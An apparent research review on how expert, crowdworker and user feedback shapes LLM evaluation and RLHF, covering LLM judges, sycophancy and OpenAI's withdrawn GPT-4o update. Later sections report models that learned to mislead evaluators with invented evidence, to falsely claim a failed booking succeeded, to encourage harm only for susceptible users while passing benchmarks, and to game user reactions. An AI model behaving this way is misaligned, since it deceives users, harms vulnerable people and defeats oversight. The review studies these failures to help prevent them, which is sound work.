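The first two rows are conversions from the paper's odds ratios, which can make preferences look stronger than they are. When judging quality, the trained writers chose the human excerpt almost three times as often as the prompted AI one. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.13 for this comparison and describes it as nearly an eightfold preference for human writing. The eightfold figure is larger because the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds.

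On writing quality, general readers' agreement with one another beyond chance was only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Their choices were not pure noise, so adding more readers would not bring the result closer to the trained writers' verdict. If each general reader independently has a 57% chance of choosing the prompted AI excerpt, the majority of 19 readers chooses it 73% of the time, and so sides with the trained writers less often than a single reader does.

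The trained writers were much less likely to choose an excerpt that detection software flagged as AI-written, but flagging made little difference to the general readers' choices. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among the trained writers, and the three measured features of style together accounted for about 25%, leaving most of it unexplained. The software rarely flagged excerpts from fine-tuned models, and with these excerpts the gap between the groups on writing quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12.

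So the same two groups can disagree a lot about one model's output and much less about another's. The trained writers had also written the human excerpts. None of them judged their own work, but they may have favoured writing like their own. The models date from 2024, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well current models write from a prompt.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the features behind such preferences in five older sets of story ratings by 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that person would rate higher, then checked which features the model relied on. For the mostly non-expert group, the main features were readability, sentence structure and a varied vocabulary. For the mostly expert group, they were variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes of mood. But the groups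 had mostly read different stories, so part of the difference may come from the stories rather than the readers. In one set, business students compared stories by a small AI model with stories by average writers, while in another, experts compared stories by AI models with stories from *The New Yorker*.

### Long answers and professional advice

When non-experts judge factual answers, their oversights may matter more than their preferences. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between pairs of paragraph-length answers and explain their choices. The team compared 50 of these explanations with 50 written by crowdworkers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web.

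Both the experts and the crowdworkers cared most about whether an answer was easy to follow. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. One expert, for example, rejected an answer because it claimed that blood thinners break up clots. The crowdworkers could check claims only against the documents that the system had found. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers more often based their choice on whether an answer was short and specific.

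This comparison doesn't show how often the groups would choose different answers, because they judged answers to different questions. The experts' explanations were also about three times as long, so they had more room to mention accuracy. The answers came from models that are several generations old.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. Experts marked 22 chatbot answers about this kind of abuse as perfect. Other participants rated how confident they felt about following the chatbots' advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings for the perfect answers did not differ significantly from their ratings for the rest. This is weak evidence because so few answers were marked perfect and the participants weren't rating accuracy. Still, it gives developers a reason not to assume that users will feel more confident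 about better advice.

### Whom do LLM judges agree with?

An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a person. Developers usually check the judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, so the result can depend on which people they ask.

Jha tested three judges on a sample of MultiPref, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The table covers the comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict both times.

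| Judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gap shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when Jha includes the comparisons on which a judge gave contradictory verdicts, and for two of the judges it is no longer clearly different from zero. Other choices mattered more than the choice of annotators. Swapping the order of the answers reversed a judge's verdict in 24% to 45% of cases. When Jha changed only the format of one judge's verdicts, fewer than half matched its earlier ones.

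It isn't clear why the judges lean towards the crowd. Jha suggests that the companies may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but has no information about their training data. Jha first attributed this to noise, then withdrew that explanation because the judge whose verdicts contradicted each other most often also leaned most towards the crowd.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap with an older judge, GPT-4. The researchers wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health. For each subject, ten professionals and ten lay people chose between two AI answers. GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time, but with dietitians 64% and with clinical psychologists 60%. If these are shares of the 25 prompts, the differences are four or five prompts per subject. Instructing GPT-4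 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the professionals by only 4 percentage points.

In their explanations, the professionals pointed out problems that GPT-4 often overlooked. One dietitian objected that an answer failed to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the professionals wanted only as much detail as a client could use.

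An LLM judge can come closer to experts when it answers specific questions. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person tried to support another. One of the 21 questions was whether the supporter had given unsolicited advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, was also given examples of rated conversations. Its median agreement with the experts was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was about the same as the experts' agreement with one another, 0.58. The crowdworkers' ratings were less reliable.

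This is compatible with Jha's result, because "Which answer is better?" leaves the judge to decide what matters, while Kumar and colleagues' questions largely specified this in advance. The studies also used different models and tasks, so neither shows that specific questions would remove the lean towards the crowd in MultiPref. Either way, a developer who reports that a judge agrees with people 80% of the time should also say who those people were.

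### When the choice of annotators matters

Experts and non-experts differ most when an answer has a fault that only trained people notice or mind, such as a mistranslated phrase, a stale image in a story or unsafe dietary advice. They can also differ when a good but unusual answer is harder for a layperson to check, as with the paraphrased translation. On general prompts, most of the evidence is consistent with the two groups having similar preferences and both making many random errors.

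A developer can therefore use either group to rank models on general prompts if the models are far enough apart. Jha estimates that two models less than 4.3 percentage points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks when the annotators change. That threshold doesn't apply to specialist tasks. When judging writing quality, trained writers preferred the human writers' work to that of prompted AI models by a wide margin, while general readers preferred the AI models' work.

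Individual labels matter more for training a reward model than for ranking systems. If crowdworkers consistently choose the more literal translation, the reward model can learn to score literal translations higher, even when the errors cancel out in a ranking. Jha expects disagreement between groups to affect reward models but didn't train any.

Training data can also mix experts and non-experts without anyone deciding how much weight each group should get. For its experiments on MultiPref, *ResponseRank* randomly picked one of the four labels for each comparison, so on average half of its training labels came from experts and half from crowdworkers. This is reasonable if the groups differ only by chance, but on a question about medication it gives a layperson's guess the same weight as a pharmacist's judgement.

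## What does a language model learn from raters who cannot check its answers?

Raters who can't tell which answer is correct still have to pick one, so they judge by visible qualities such as clarity, detail, confidence and agreeableness. A reward model fitted to their choices learns to give higher scores to answers with those qualities. Training the language model against that reward model makes its answers show more of them, so raters may prefer the new answers even if they are no more accurate.

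### Picking the best of n answers

Imagine raters who see an answer's fluency perfectly but its accuracy barely. With enough of their labels, the reward model comes to score answers as

score = fluency + c × accuracy

where c, the weight on accuracy, is only 0.1. The units are standard deviations from the model's average answer, so an answer with a fluency of 1 is more fluent than about 84% of what the model writes.

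Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use such a score. The model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The average accuracy of that answer is

m(n) × (c + ρ) / √(1 + c² + 2cρ)

Here m(n) is the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between fluency and accuracy across the model's answers. If c + ρ is negative, choosing by score lowers accuracy. This happens when more accurate answers tend to be less fluent by a large enough margin, for example because correct answers need more qualifications.

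| Answers to choose from | Fluency | Accuracy, unrelated to fluency (ρ = 0) | Accuracy, at the cost of fluency (ρ = −0.3) | Accuracy, same cost but raters weigh both equally (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.76 | 0.18 | −0.36 | 1.04 |
| 64 | 2.33 | 0.23 | −0.48 | 1.39 |

Choosing from 64 answers raises fluency by 2.33 standard deviations, while accuracy either rises by a tenth as much or falls. More labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of c more precise, because the raters all neglect accuracy.

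A real reward model also predicts its own raters imperfectly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained language models against a reward model with increasing strength. Labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher scores from the reward model went with lower ratings from labellers. OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes a summary from this late stage that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Any labeller can see that this is bad, so the developer finds out and trains less, but labellers can't warn the developer about faults they don't notice.

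### Summaries that copied

OpenAI ran into this problem in one of the first attempts to train language models on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times for each kind of text. The resulting models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

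The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they liked them slightly less than summaries from a program that only copied the first three sentences of each text.

Copying did have an advantage, because a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries from the model trained on the labels were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

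This doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which is quick, and that the team hadn't noticed this. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Choosing at random would give 25% agreement.

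Judging a summary of a Reddit post takes no special knowledge, so the labellers could have checked the summaries properly. Raters who don't check answers can therefore have the same effect on a model as raters who can't.

### Better labellers, longer summaries

For the next project, OpenAI changed how it worked with labellers. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. During paid training they labelled a shared set of examples, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller had to write down what each one seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

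On one set of comparisons, contract labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. By this measure, the labellers reflected a researcher's preferences as well as another researcher did. Each comparison was between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

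The two groups of labellers also seem to have judged copying differently. The 2019 labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report that copying did poorly with their labellers on Reddit posts, although they had also filtered the posts and summaries. On news articles, their labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked. At least some of the apparent labelling mistakes in 2019 were probably fair judgments of poor reference summaries.

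Even carefully selected labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing summaries of the maximum length. Labellers preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length.

The reward model favored longer summaries more strongly than people did. The researchers had people make small edits that improved summaries, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, however, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model had probably learned to use length as a proxy for quality, because the two were often correlated in its training data.

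It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the labellers, because the team used larger models and a different training schedule as well. Leaving out labels from workers who agreed less with others did not make the reward model more accurate. Labels that the workers were unsure about were still worth keeping.

### Whose judgement the labels stand for

A developer who screens labellers for agreement must choose whose judgements they should match. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labellers who extend the designers' judgement from those who provide independent evidence, and its main example of the first kind is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates on how well they matched the researchers' rankings, with 75% agreement as a rough minimum. They also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

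Anthropic did nearly the opposite that year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not on whether they agreed with anyone. Those qualities were easy to assess, and the team guessed that people who wrote well and led interesting discussions would also be better judges of the replies. It hoped, as Coyne recounts, that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

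Both approaches reduce random errors but do little about shared errors. If the researchers overlook a kind of mistake, screening labellers for agreement with them favours those who overlook it too. A labeller can pass an agreement test or write excellent prompts without being able to tell whether a drug dose is right.

OpenAI's screening may not have changed the labels much. Contractors who had not taken the test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed it, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. The model had therefore learned to give answers that similar contractors also liked, though this doesn't show that either group could spot errors.

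InstructGPT did become more accurate where contractors could check the facts. In tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A contractor can find an invented detail without expert knowledge when the source is on the same screen. Explicit instructions may also help. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", and thought this was probably why its models had become somewhat more honest.

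### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is harder to prevent when raters cannot check answers, because an agreeable answer is pleasant to read and the rater may not know it is wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model was too flattering. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already examined preference labels as a possible cause of sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

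"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 of the comparisons made by Anthropic's crowdworkers. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices when the other features were equal. It predicted their choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

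Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so two answers that differed only in the strongest feature would split the votes about 56 to 44.

Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify such a preference. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from its original behaviour. If λ is the weight of that penalty, the best the model can do is

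new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

A 56% preference corresponds to a reward of ln(56/44), or about 0.24. With λ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, this reward would multiply the odds of the preferred feature by about 124, raising its frequency from 10% of answers to 93%. Real training stops short of this optimum. The same formula also amplifies a preference for truth, so whether the model becomes more sycophantic depends on which preference is stronger when the two conflict.

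This may be why the results of training were mixed. Sharma and colleagues measured Claude 2's sycophancy as Anthropic trained it with reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to adjust its feedback to what users said they liked and to repeat their mistakes about who had written a poem, but not every form of sycophancy increased. Some sycophancy was already present when the reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be the only cause.

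The team also tested directly whether people prefer the truth to a well-written falsehood. For each of 266 common misconceptions, crowdworkers without internet access compared two replies to a user who believed it. One reply explained why the user was wrong, and the other was sycophantic, agreeing with the user persuasively. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human labels, scored the sycophantic reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful reply corrected the user without explaining why, the reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

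The researchers had picked each of these replies as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Strong training against a reward model would produce similar replies, but we can't infer from this how often they occur in ordinary data.

### When agreement is the right answer

Agreeing with the user isn't sycophantic if the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates cases by whether the user's claim was valid. The paper used a language model to grade the replies in three preference datasets, after checking that its grades matched people's on about 92% of a test sample. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable.

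| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, the crowdworkers favoured agreement mostly where it was appropriate, at least in these two categories. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for one of two models' answers, they favoured agreement most strongly in response to invalid moral claims. Community Alignment's annotators, whose ratings form a dataset designed to capture diverse values, slightly preferred replies that resisted such claims.

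Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not simply teach models to flatter people. This is a useful correction, but it doesn't make the data safe to train on. If users in a dataset are mostly right, responses that agree with them will usually deserve high ratings, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. It would then reward agreement with users who are wrong, even though the raters made few mistakes.

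The differences between the datasets suggest that it matters who gives the labels and what they are asked to do. But they don't isolate the effect of expertise, because each group saw different conversations and had different instructions. The paper also finds causes that don't involve raters. For example, putting a user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

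### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the whole mechanism. They trained small language models with ordinary RLHF methods and had people judge the models' answers before and after training.

In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (typically several thousand words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators, who could run their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The 35 passage evaluators included many teachers, writers and editors, and the 10 program evaluators were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

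The time limits applied only to these evaluators, not to the training reward. For the passages, the team trained one model on votes from Chatbot Arena and another on judgements of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Passing the two tests correlated better with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

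| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passages, judges without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in every case, but the answers barely became more correct. When a model was trained on rewards from judges who had no time limit, evaluators ended up wrong about its answers more often than chance. On passage questions that this model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. For programs, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points.

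The models had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to build consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, but still failed more demanding tests. Work by Hosking and colleagues, which Wen and colleagues cite, shows that people also approve flawed answers that sound assertive.

Nobody had trained the models to deceive. The best-of-n example predicts this result when the reward reflects what raters can see and the training is strong enough. The lack of deliberate training may also make the problem hard to find by other means. In earlier work, a technique that analyses a model's internal activity detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance here.

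The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model could earn more approval by being right, but it could also write a better argument when it is wrong, so we can't tell from the results which effect would dominate today.

### Do experts reward the same things?

Replacing the raters with experts may not help. Xu and colleagues found that experts also like clear writing, and experts can run out of time too. Wen and colleagues describe their evaluators as experts, and the programming students among them could read and run code, but training the model still made their verdicts worse.

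Experts can be useful even if fluency sways them. In the best-of-n example, accuracy rises as long as c is greater than −ρ. Suppose more accurate answers tend to be less fluent, with a ρ of −0.3, and raters choose from 64 answers. Raters with a c of 0.1 lower accuracy by 0.48 standard deviations. Experts with a c of 0.5 raise it by 0.48, even though they care twice as much about fluency as about accuracy. A modest difference between raters can therefore determine whether training makes the model more or less accurate.

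Expertise raises c only if experts notice errors that others miss and have time to look for them. A pharmacist who skims an answer about a drug may notice a dangerous dose at once but overlook a fabricated reference. Training against the pharmacist's labels would reduce dosing errors but would not discourage the model from inventing references. For a summary of a Reddit post, paying a layperson to read carefully would probably raise c as much as hiring a professional would. Tools that help raters check answers can raise c for both experts and laypeople.

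### The same model with different raters

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a language model the same way, one on expert labels and the other on non-expert labels, and then check both models' answers independently. Few studies come close to this, and none of the language-model experiments described above does it.

In an early study from 2016, Waseem trained classifiers to detect hate speech using labels from experts and from amateurs. The classifiers trained on experts' labels did better, and the amateurs were more likely to call a post hate speech. But these classifiers only predicted labels, so the study can't show what happens when a model is trained to write answers that raters approve of, and training rewards answers whose flaws the raters miss.

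The two passage experiments by Wen and colleagues started from the same model but used different sources of human judgement. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points after training on labels from judges with unlimited time, and by 23.5 points after training on Chatbot Arena votes. Giving labellers unlimited time didn't prevent the increase. But the two sets of labels covered different material, and neither came from people chosen for their expertise.

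Sharma and colleagues estimated the most that better raters could achieve. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 replies with a model instructed to be sycophantic and had a judge pick one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used for Claude 2 picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, who always preferred a truthful reply if there was one, would still have picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time. Real experts would presumably fall between the two, but nobody has measured where.

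A developer could run a first direct test with existing data by fitting one reward model to the experts' labels in MultiPref and another to the crowdworkers', then training a copy of the same language model against each. The difference between the two trained models might be hard to detect, because the experts and crowdworkers rarely had clearly opposite preferences and training results vary from run to run. A more informative test would use questions on which a wrong answer looks right to anyone outside the field.

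## What changes when a product's own users supply the feedback?

Someone who asks a chatbot to help word an apology to a friend knows that friend, while a hired rater doesn't, however qualified. But users have no obligation to give the developer careful feedback, and the developer can't insert test questions into their conversations to check who is paying attention.

### Five kinds of signal

The simplest signal is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. This isn't a preference label, because the user didn't compare two answers. The developer can train a reward model to predict the reaction, or use a training method that accepts unpaired good and bad examples. When ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better, the user's choice is a preference label. Other signals come from what people do with an answer.

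| Signal | What the developer records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A reaction to one answer | Some people click far more readily than others |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the user picked | The user may pick at random to get on with the conversation |
| Edit | What the user changed in a draft | An unchanged sentence may be good or merely unread |
| Accepted code | Whether a programmer kept a suggestion | The programmer may rewrite or delete it later |
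| Continued use | Whether the user carries on or comes back | People also carry on when the first answer failed |

Of the kinds of feedback users give, an edit is the closest to a demonstration, because the user writes what the agent should have written. Continued use is the hardest to interpret, since a long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it or still hasn't got what they asked for.

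### What users know, and when they know it

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts, which now cover subjects that hired annotators may not know. This is clearly true of a chemist asking about her own experiment, and the developer doesn't have to pay for her expertise. It is less true of a patient asking what a test result means. The patient knows why they are asking better than any physician could, but is no better able than a crowdworker to notice a false answer.

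Users' main advantage over hired experts is that they can find out whether an answer worked. A programmer can run code within seconds, so their feedback can reflect the result. Someone who asks how to settle a quarrel may have to wait weeks to learn whether the advice helped. If they rate it immediately, they are judging how it reads.

Most users don't click a feedback button, and the ones who do aren't a random sample. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each satisfy users with 70% of their answers. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the satisfying answers from the first version and 3% of those from the second, which is more charming. Out of 100,000 answers each, the first version gets 700 thumbs-ups and the second gets 2,100. A developer who counts thumbs-ups sees a threefold improvement, although both versions satisfied users equally often.

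### How users rate an AI that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people rate answers that approve of what they did. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

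In two further experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes, as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a single reply, either approving or disapproving. The table shows the estimated effect of the approving reply, compared with the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second experiment (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
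|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise, but the difference was modest. In the experiment with real conflicts, ratings typically varied by about 1.4 points, judging by the paper's margin of error. A randomly chosen participant with the approving AI would have given a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. Training can turn a preference of this size into a strong tendency in the model, as it can with the similar preference in paid raters' labels.

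Participants didn't seem to recognise the approval as flattery. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people called the AI objective or fair about as often whether or not it flattered them. Users who mistake agreement for impartial judgment have no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and included no balanced reply, so the results don't show that users prefer flattery to tactful honesty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this omission and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had good reason to dislike an AI that condemned them. That objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the disapproving reply matched the Reddit verdict.

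The participants were also paid to fill in a survey, so everyone gave a rating. In a real product, people who feel flattered may be more or less likely than others to give one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared later the same week and describes the training and testing in more detail.

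OpenAI trains these updates against several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it.

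OpenAI's own testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each model before its release, were less comfortable. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but hadn't made it part of the tests that decide a release. It released the update with good numbers in its favour and a few people's impressions against it.

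The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, it was endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

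The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use, much the same signals that the update had trained the model to improve. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them.

OpenAI knows from its own records what it changed, how the tests came out and what the testers told it. It is less sure about the cause, and in its second account it calls its explanation an early assessment. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

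The first account was more definite, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports the obvious check of training the same update again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models.

OpenAI promised to block future releases on the basis of qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good. But one case, chosen because it went wrong, isn't enough to show that OpenAI should trust a few experts over many users. To know how much weight the testers' unease deserves, we would also need to know how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The testers were experts in how a model should behave, so they might not have noticed a wrong answer about medicine.

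OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would help with advice whose faults show up later. But a developer still has to measure that satisfaction, and return visits are a poor measure because Cheng's participants were more inclined to return to the AI that gave approving responses.

### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a more controlled test in a live product. Users could leave a "Love" reaction on a chatbot's message. The team trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict how likely a message was to get one, and used its scores as one of several rewards in training the chatbot. It then randomly assigned users to one of three models, trained with no weight on P[Love] (the baseline), moderate weight or heavy weight. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

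The more weight P[Love] had in training, the more Love reactions the model received. The team read the responses and found that mainly the model's personality had changed. The model trained with the most weight on P[Love] had also begun to end conversations unnecessarily.

Users may tend to leave a heart on a warm goodbye. If so, the reward model would learn to score goodbyes highly, and the chatbot could get more hearts by saying goodbye sooner, even if no user wanted shorter conversations.

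Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence about cause than the GPT-4o case, because the three groups differed only in which model they got. It shows that training on user reactions makes users react more. But the reactions were both the target of the training and the measure of its success, so the gain doesn't show that people got better help. The team found the premature goodbyes by reading the responses.

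### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A hired annotator usually judges answers to someone else's prompt, so the model has no information about the person who will grade it. A product's user has often told the model a lot about themselves before rating its answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied whether a model can learn to exploit that information.

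The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each response positive or negative. Training then made the kinds of response with positive ratings more likely and those with negative ratings less likely. The team repeated this over several rounds, each time using conversations with the latest version of the model.

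In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. A real traveller would eventually find out, but by then their positive feedback would already be in the training data. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded the model for giving it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

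That isn't surprising if every user rewards it. In a more realistic version of the second setting, only 2% of users rewarded it, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% while still giving everyone else sound advice.

Suppose 90% of susceptible users would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement and 20% would give one to sound advice, while for other users the figures are 10% and 80%. An agent would then get the most thumbs-ups by giving harmful encouragement to susceptible users and sound advice to everyone else.

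| The model's behaviour | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

A developer watching overall approval would see a gain of 1.4 percentage points and might well release the model. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

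Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before training. The test prompts didn't contain the personal details that set off the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was mixing ordinary safety data into the training, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. The other was having another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

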